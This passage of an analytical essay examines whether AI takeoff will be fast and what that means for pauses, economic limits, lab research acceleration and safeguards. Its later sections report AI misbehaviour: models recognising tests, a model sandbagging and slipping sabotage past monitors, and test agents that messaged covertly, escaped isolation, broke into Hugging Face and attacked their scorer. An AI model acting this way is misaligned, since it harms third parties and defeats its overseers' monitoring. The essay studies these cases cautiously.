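Gan also repeats the analysis for a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, but resets the hazard so that this takeoff still has a 75% risk. This checks whether the conclusions about pauses and limits hold on a longer timescale. It doesn't show whether a slower takeoff is safer, because Gan gave both takeoffs the same risk at full speed.

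### What if only one country slows down?

The scenarios so far assume that everyone slows down together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that keeps going at full speed. The rival starts six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows as it gets closer and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely.

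The first column of results is based on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries when either one completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner can then protect everybody. The second is based on the assumption that each country stays dangerous until it completes its own takeoff.

| What the leader does while its rival races | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until each country finishes |
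|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Obeys a limit on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |

Under the first assumption, one country's restraint can raise the risk for the whole world. If we ignore the rival, the limit on monthly risk cuts the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and using older models cuts it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the rival time to build extremely capable AI with less safety knowledge. Under the limit, the chance that the rival causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47%.

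The 12-month pause does much better because it comes at the start. The leader learns about safety while both countries' AIs are still relatively weak, and resumes just before its rival would overtake it. Domestic rules can therefore have very different effects abroad, even if they all reduce the danger at home.

Under the second assumption, that the danger doesn't end until both countries finish, the limit on monthly risk no longer raises the total, and using older models slightly lowers it. But the leader's pause no longer helps much, because the rival still goes on to complete a dangerous takeoff. The risk after the pause falls from 94% to 62% if the rival learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the rival keeps its own slower research but adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the risk is 47%. A leading country might therefore want to give its safety research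 away, even to a competitor.

If both countries pause, they avoid the problem of being overtaken. Under the first assumption, the risk is 27% if both pause for 12 months and about 7% if both pause for 24. Gan finds that an agreement to pause gets harder to sustain as computing power grows, because either country could then secretly catch up or break away more quickly.

These figures describe two countries with invented levels of ability and care, so their exact values mean little. The mechanism behind them is more convincing. Slowing down the more careful developer gives a less careful one a larger role in the most dangerous period, and this could happen between companies as well as countries.

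### Can slower growth be more dangerous?

Some economists argue that slower technological progress could increase the total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies existential catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill everyone or permanently reduce the world's welfare to about zero. The paper considers what happens if all technologies advance faster together.

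Faster progress might lower the total risk for two main reasons. It shortens the time people spend at each level of technology, which reduces their exposure to its dangers. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and later fall as society grows wealthier. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows a similar path.

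In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the key assumption that some risky technology already exists, so stopping growth leaves people exposed to it forever. Earlier work often treated a world without growth as perfectly safe. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth lowers the total risk as well as making people richer.

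The two models differ in where safety comes from, which is why this result seems to contradict the case for slowing AI. In Gan's model, researchers keep adding to safety knowledge while capability stands still, so waiting reduces the risk. If every technology slows down together, the technology that would make people safer also arrives later. If S in the simplified case grew with capability instead of with time, doubling the length of the takeoff would double the total state hazard and leave the total step hazard unchanged. The risk would then rise from 75% to 88%.

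A pause in AI development would probably help safety research only partly, because researchers could study existing models but may need stronger ones to discover some problems. A general economic slowdown would be a poor substitute for holding back AI capabilities while safety research continues, because it could easily delay the safety research too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also recognise that speed itself can be dangerous. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they consider the case where the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then increases the risk from developing new technologies, and the safest rate may be slower than the fastest possible, though it is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. In their 2024 abstract, they add that acceleration can increase the total risk if policy fails badly enough.

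The argument from wealth is older. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones with a 2020 one by Aschenbrenner. In both, inventors can work on ordinary or safety technology, and society gives more weight to safety as it gets richer. In Aschenbrenner's version, a larger economy faces a higher yearly risk of catastrophe until safety technology catches up. Faster growth can still lower the total risk by getting people through the dangerous years sooner.

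A critic in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that wealth may not be what matters, because countries can fund dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. This objection is serious for AI, since companies and governments often justify speed by pointing to rivals. The hopeful result also requires someone to turn the public's willingness to pay for safety into actual safeguards, which competing companies may not do.

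### How much risk is worth taking?

Even if people knew exactly how much a delay would lower the risk, they would still have to decide whether the reduction was worth the wait. Jones later studied how much existential risk people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring, and then, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, how much they should spend to reduce that risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask similar questions from the perspective of a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity.

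How much risk is acceptable depends on how much better life can get as people grow richer. Suppose that building advanced AI has a probability p of killing everyone, and otherwise multiplies the value of human life by v. Building it is better than never building it if (1 − p) × v is more than 1, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/v. If even unlimited wealth could make life only 25% better, people should accept a risk of up to 20%; if it could make life ten times better, up to 90%. If there were no limit to how good life could get, a large enough gain could justify almost any risk.

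Growiec and Prettner say that Jones's 2024 paper allows for this last possibility, so the expected gains from AI can outweigh the possible loss of everyone's future. They think it more realistic that extra wealth eventually adds very little to welfare. The planner in their model would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer never to build such AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The planner would still pay a lot for safety even if there were no limit on how good life could get.

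They also assume that AI will take over the most important decisions and that people won't be able to regain control of them. In some of their scenarios, extinction comes long afterward, either by chance or once the AI has learned something new. A few years without a catastrophe after a handover would then be weak evidence of safety, since the risk could keep accumulating.

This suggests that even a small reduction in risk can be worth a long delay, though it doesn't establish the best speed for a takeoff. In the simplified case, doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 28%, but delays the benefits of advanced AI by 18 months. Even if we gave no value to life during the wait, the delay would be worthwhile if those benefits would otherwise last more than about 13 years.

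## Will economic limits keep the takeoff gradual?

Nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* made this objection to OpenAI's early strategy, arguing that the pace depends mostly on the technology and that a company can do little except speed it up. Most hopes for a gradual takeoff therefore depend on limits that nobody has to impose, such as the supply of chips, the time experiments take and how slowly firms adopt new tools. These limits might slow the improvement of AI itself, or only its spread through the economy.

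### Do weaker versions come first?

Christiano argued in 2018 that before anybody builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful and is already transforming the economy. Investment makes this more likely. If AI is very valuable, companies will spend heavily on each version that earns money, and they will have made most of the easy improvements before the strongest version arrives. That leaves little room for a simple trick that turns a useless system into an overwhelming one.

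Yudkowsky accepts the first step in a weak sense and rejects the second. He says the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added very little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in Go performance. An AI with 95% of the necessary ideas might therefore have much less than 10% of the effect.

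Yudkowsky thinks a small change in design can open up many fields at once. His main example is the difference between chimpanzees and people, whose brains are very similar, though only people build nuclear power stations. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for useful animals, whereas engineers will be trying to produce useful AI, and progress is usually smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. The two disagree about how much this difference explains. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers might find such a change before weaker AIs have been widely adopted across the economy.

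Events since then support Christiano about the order of events. Companies have sold several generations of chatbots and coding agents, each better than the last, and have invested heavily in the next. This doesn't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky has so far been more accurate about economic output, since the world economy is growing far more slowly than the 9% a year that Christiano's eight-year doubling would require.

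Kokotajlo objected in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He argued that anybody worried about catastrophe should care about when people lose the ability to prevent one. AI that is good at persuasion, hacking or AI research could cause that loss before it raised output much. If he is right, a smooth growth curve would be poor evidence of safety.

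### The research feedback loop

AI research is the obvious place for a sudden acceleration, because better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. A simple formula shows when this research feedback loop would run away and when it would fade:

growth rate of A = R^a × A^(−b)

- A is the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work it can do on a given set of chips.
- R is research effort.
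- a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If a is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

While people do the research, R doesn't depend on A, and progress slows unless companies keep hiring or buying more chips. If AIs do all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(a − b). Each improvement then makes the next one come faster if a/b is greater than 1. If a/b is less than 1, each one comes more slowly, even though the AIs keep getting better at research.

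The table shows how long each doubling of A takes if the first one takes a year and a is 1.

| a/b | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. In reality, progress would hit some physical limit before then, though possibly only after large advances. In the bottom row, the takeoff is very gradual even though research is fully automated.

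### Chips, experiments and judgement

The formula assumes that research needs only researchers. AI companies also need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't automatically produce more chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which

pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Doubling labour alone then speeds up research by only 46%. Doubling the pace of research takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and increasing it tenfold takes about 66 times as much.

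If we put this into the feedback formula and keep computing power fixed, R rises with A^0.55 instead of A. For progress to accelerate, a/b must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Scarce chips can therefore keep progress from accelerating when it otherwise would.

But computing power is growing, and Kwa says it is tripling every year. The next table uses that figure, keeps a at 1, and shows how much software would eventually improve each year, depending on whether people or AIs did the research.

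| a/b | People do the research | AIs do the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.4 | 2-fold | 20-fold |
| 2 | 2.7-fold | Keeps accelerating |

The third row weakens the case that scarce chips will keep the takeoff gradual. The loop doesn't run away, but software still improves about 20-fold every year as long as companies can keep tripling their computing power. In the first three rows, software progress would slow if growth in computing power slowed. A tight chip supply therefore does slow the takeoff, but only while it stays tight.

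Restraining software could speed up the takeoff later. If companies hold back their training runs while chip factories keep producing, they build up spare computing power that they could use all at once. Sam Altman gave this as one reason why an early takeoff might be slower than a late one. A commenter on the same essay suggests restraining hardware instead, since the supply chain is fragile and consists of a few firms in several countries, so a small number of them could slow everyone down.

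Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a drug project spends 80% of its time on analysis and 20% waiting for trials. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast analysis would make it only five times faster. This is a strong reason to expect slow change in medicine, construction and manufacturing, but a weaker one in AI research, where much of the experimental work is done on computers.

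Human judgement could be the scarcest input. If AIs can write any amount of code but people must still decide which ideas are worth testing, extra AI labour will help less and less. In the formula, this would have much the same effect as a fixed supply of chips.

### Has the loop started?

Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa estimates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, an eightfold increase in code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). By Greenblatt's estimate, research would then go 1.77 times as fast.

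Kwa also considers whether the rest of the job might be a strict bottleneck. If every hour of coding required a fixed amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work already takes half of researchers' time. Code output rose eightfold, so either the bottleneck is much looser than that or a lot of the new code is worth very little. The second explanation is plausible, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job and people use it for small conveniences they would never have built by hand. Correcting for length alone lowers Kwa's estimate of the increase in researcher productivity to a factor of about two, which would make research about 1.5 times as fast.

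The company's own estimates rose during the year. In April, according to Kwa, it said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. By August it said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company was less certain in the private version of the August report. METR calculated from the report's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

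METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

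Other reasonable ways of calculating this number give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. METR thinks perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If so, AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), close to Kwa's result. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on data from the same company.

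Outsiders cannot check the rest because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to estimate a/b. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

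In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR's staff aren't confident about this, because they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more. thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away.

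A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop will run away, though. If AI multiplies research labour by 3.5, the pace doubles whatever the value of a/b. The ratio determines what happens next. If it is low, the pace would drift back down as ideas got harder to find, unless companies kept adding chips or AI labour. The most important evidence will be whether the pace rises again in 2027, and by how much more than the growth in chips can explain.

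Some of the acceleration also had causes other than AI research labour. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted held-out results. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the trend once without starting a feedback loop. METR also thinks that causes other than AI research labour probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

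### What AI researchers still do badly

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. On the original chart, it doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

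AI models continued to improve on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but they did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, which neither computers nor people can do for a new research direction.

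OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation at another company. The company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. The central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One researcher told the company that he was better than the agents at choosing ideas, but was not at all sure this would last.

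OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much labour would slow research by about 25%, and losing that much computing power would slow it by about 15%. If staff judged correctly, the agents were speeding up research by 17% to 32%, far less than a doubling.

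Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that those who used the company's best internal model thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. By the same formula, research would go nearly four times as fast, about double what METR found. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The model they used was much weaker, but the experiment is still a good reason to prefer measured output to surveys.

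In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks mislead forecasters in a similar way, because test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark, and these are neater than real work. He compares the benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on what agents achieve in ordinary use. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied, and the gap is widening.

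This is the best evidence for a more gradual takeoff, because it comes from actual AI research. But as agents improve, staff give them harder or vaguer jobs, which holds down the success rate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate. Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust a forecast of year-long autonomous projects in 2027, but they don't show that progress is slow.

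### Christiano's forecast

Christiano, who made the classic argument for a slow takeoff, now thinks a very fast one could be close. thezvi (2026) quotes him in November as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, by which he means AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, within a year if developers don't slow down. He says his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it has.

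Two things changed his mind in the autumn. AI systems got much better at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's work at Anthropic suggested that the pace had roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months. He notes that this doubling already includes the effects of diminishing returns and scarce computing power. He thinks ten years of AI progress could happen in one.

On Greenblatt's formula, that would take about 27 times as much research labour if computing power also tripled. Christiano and Wiblin describe a near future with billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything, which would supply far more than that. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether AIs acquire the judgement that METR and OpenAI still find lacking. Without it, more agents will mostly produce more code for people to evaluate. The agents would also need chips, which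 would then be unavailable for experiments.

Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind his estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, and that any such number is subjective opinion. An estimate below one third would be reasonable. But many careful people underestimated AI progress in 2026. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% that year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, but by November, according to thezvi, he was extrapolating Anthropic's data to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

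If superintelligence arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year, there would hardly be time for the four-year doubling that Christiano predicted in 2018. His prediction could still come true if the physical economy took several more years to catch up.

### Fast laboratories in a slow economy

The rest of the economy is changing much more slowly than the AI labs. The figures for firms below come from a US Census Bureau survey question, cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic, which used its own models to judge which work Claude had led, under human supervision.

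| Measure | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | March to October 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | March to October 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led | Under 1% | 26% | February to August 2026 |
| Share of US firms that use AI | 18% | 22% | Eight months |

If adoption kept growing by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years for half of US firms to use AI. In the same time, a task length that doubled every four months would double 14 times. The difference is very large, although neither trend is likely to continue unchanged for so long, and the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how heavily each one uses it.

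Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow adoption, and so far they have been right. In their account, adoption is slow because other organisations have to reorganise their work. This argument works less well for AI research, because an AI company has to reorganise only its own work and doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or cautious managers elsewhere. It can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, or even earlier.

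AI laboratories still depend on the wider economy for money. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at public prices, 62% more than in September. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, or almost $6 million a year. AI companies have to pay for this, and for their new chips, out of revenue or investment. Dwarkesh Patel and Christiano discussed in an interview why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. If customers adopt AI slowly for long enough, investors may stop paying for computing power to triple every year, and software progress would then slow too.

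This limit could easily take effect too late. Investors respond to expected profits, so evidence of rapid progress inside a laboratory could attract more money even while ordinary firms were barely using existing models. Governments might also fund AI for military reasons. A funding shortage would be most likely to slow AI after progress had already disappointed people, when a slowdown is least needed.

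The public may not see the fastest progress. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent gains come from unreleased internal models that finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of improvement hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Growth statistics would reflect the progress even later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

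Economic limits will therefore probably keep the transformation of factories, hospitals and offices fairly gradual for some years, unless AI becomes capable enough to overcome them. They give much less assurance that the capabilities of the most advanced AI, which safeguards have to withstand, will grow gradually. A government that waited to act until AI affected output or employment could find that laboratories were already several model generations ahead.

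## What happens to the safeguards if capabilities rise quickly?

Companies mostly design, test and repair safeguards at the speed of human organisations. If AI improves much faster, a safeguard could be adequate when installed and useless a year later. Tests on weaker systems might stop predicting how stronger ones behave, repairs might arrive too late, and AIs might learn to recognise the tests. One developer might also get so far ahead that nobody else could check its AI or resist it.

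### When tests stop predicting

Nobody can test an AI that doesn't exist yet. If a model goes through 3,000 separate trials without misbehaving, its failure rate in trials like those is very probably below 0.1%, but this result applies only to that model in those situations. The faster AI improves, the more the next model will differ from the one that passed.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a sharp break that he called the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to carry over to almost every field but its good behaviour doesn't carry over with them. An AI with wrong beliefs is corrected when its plans fail, but nothing similar corrects wrong aims, since true beliefs and good plans are useful for almost any aim. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors desires that led them to have children,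 and this worked well until people became clever enough to invent contraception.

A faster turn makes the problem worse, though the argument doesn't strictly depend on speed. If the turn took years, developers would see some models that had only begun to behave differently, and could study them. But a turn that took weeks might happen between two rounds of testing, so that developers went from a safe model to an unsafe one without seeing any in between.

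Today's models give some reason to doubt Soares. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how learning from human writing has given them a better grasp of human values than many researchers expected. But even optimists say this evidence comes from the easier cases. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once they are. Amodei thinks trouble is especially likely around the point where AIs overtake people, because they can then do many more things, including deceiving people. These researchers don't say the change must be sudden. But if they are right, the good results so far come mostly from AIs in which Soares wouldn't expect the problem to appear yet.

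### When repairs arrive too late

Suppose a company takes 12 months to notice, understand and repair a dangerous fault. If the length of task that AIs can handle doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in that time (2 to the power 12/7). If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8. The table gives the growth for other delays, and for a takeoff in which task length doubles every two months.

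| Time to repair | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A company comfortable with 3.3-fold growth during repairs would have just under seven months to finish them if the doubling time fell from seven months to four, and less than three and a half months if it fell to two.

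The table shows how outdated a repair could be by the time it is installed. Engineers might design it for an AI that can do an hour's work and install it on one that can do a day's. But task length does not measure danger. An AI that can work on a spreadsheet for eight hours may be no more dangerous than one that can do so for an hour, and danger could rise steeply while task length stayed the same, for example if many AIs started working together.

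Delay can also let a fault spread. If a company keeps training models without noticing a fault that helps them score well, the training will strengthen it. The company then has to fix the models as well as the original weakness.

### When AIs recognise the test

Repairing faults faster doesn't help if the tests miss them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that AIs can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Developers have mainly responded by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which works only as long as the model includes the reasoning that matters.

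AI models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It also stresses that most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors.

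OpenAI says that Astra is nevertheless better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has become harder. Suppose the older model commits 100 violations and the monitor catches 90. If the newer model gets 45 flags, it may have committed 50 violations with the monitor still catching 90%, or 100 violations with the monitor catching only 45%. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope, but these could also mislead if Astra recognised that it was being tested.

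### When one developer pulls ahead

A lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when progress is fast. If two developers are six months apart, the leader's AI can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the other's can when that length doubles every seven months, and 8 times as long when it doubles every two. At the faster pace, the same lead is more likely to be the decisive one Kokotajlo fears, which would let the leading developer, or its AI, overpower everybody else.

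The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks that no new model will confer such a lead. His reasons, quoted in Transformer, are that new models need a great deal of capital, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been extremely smooth. This is a good argument that no single model will suddenly put its developer far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker if a company stays six months ahead while everybody speeds up, because that lead can become decisive without any break in the trend.

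A developer with a large lead could in principle use that time to work on safety. According to thezvi, Christiano worries that AI companies' security is too poor for this to work. If a company built a very powerful model and delayed using it, somebody might steal it, leaving the company in a close race with a less careful rival. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

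### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was meant to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), concludes that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

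Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group. An agent stuck on one of these found it could leave messages for the others through an internal service that supplied them all with software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

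Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data for any task. They could have submitted it, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. A test of single agents would have missed what they did as a group. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the group, and that together they did things that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have done alone.

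Some agents thought private data at Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked. They got in with login details that people had accidentally exposed online, then found further weaknesses. About 700 agents joined the attack, though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR's version is more worrying, because an AI that attacks the process judging it is harder to correct than one that copies answers.

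| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the internal service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test needn't stop |
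| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service; staff find the intrusion, rebuild the service and close the known holes |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about agents attacking its own systems |
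| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice that the agents had got back onto the internet, and nine days to connect them with an attack that began on 11 July. An alert about a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, led to the discovery. Two days earlier, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's teams had first seen agents doing something similar nearly eight weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

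The repair in early July shows how speed can defeat safeguards. OpenAI's staff acted within about a day of discovering the intrusion, which is fast by normal standards. But they closed only the holes they knew about, and agents found another within a day of the restart. By then the problem was also in the model itself. OpenAI says it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board, and that the training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

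### Which protections were missing?

OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do at their best, so it had deliberately run them without the filters that block dangerous hacking, the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, and the second AI that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, the normal commercial setup made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely, and the reviewing AI would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own findings, made after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers if it applied evenly, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

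The protections that were running shared a weakness, an internal service meant to give agents software without internet access. Agents used it to get around two kinds of isolation, reaching the internet and communicating with each other. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the reasoning of agents in tests like this one. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

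The investigation showed how hard it is for people to keep up. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to give most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. One described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the copies lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

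This dependence on AI is likely to increase. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The July agents wrote frankly about what they were doing, but if later models write as Astra does, future investigators may have less useful text to examine.

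### The British tests

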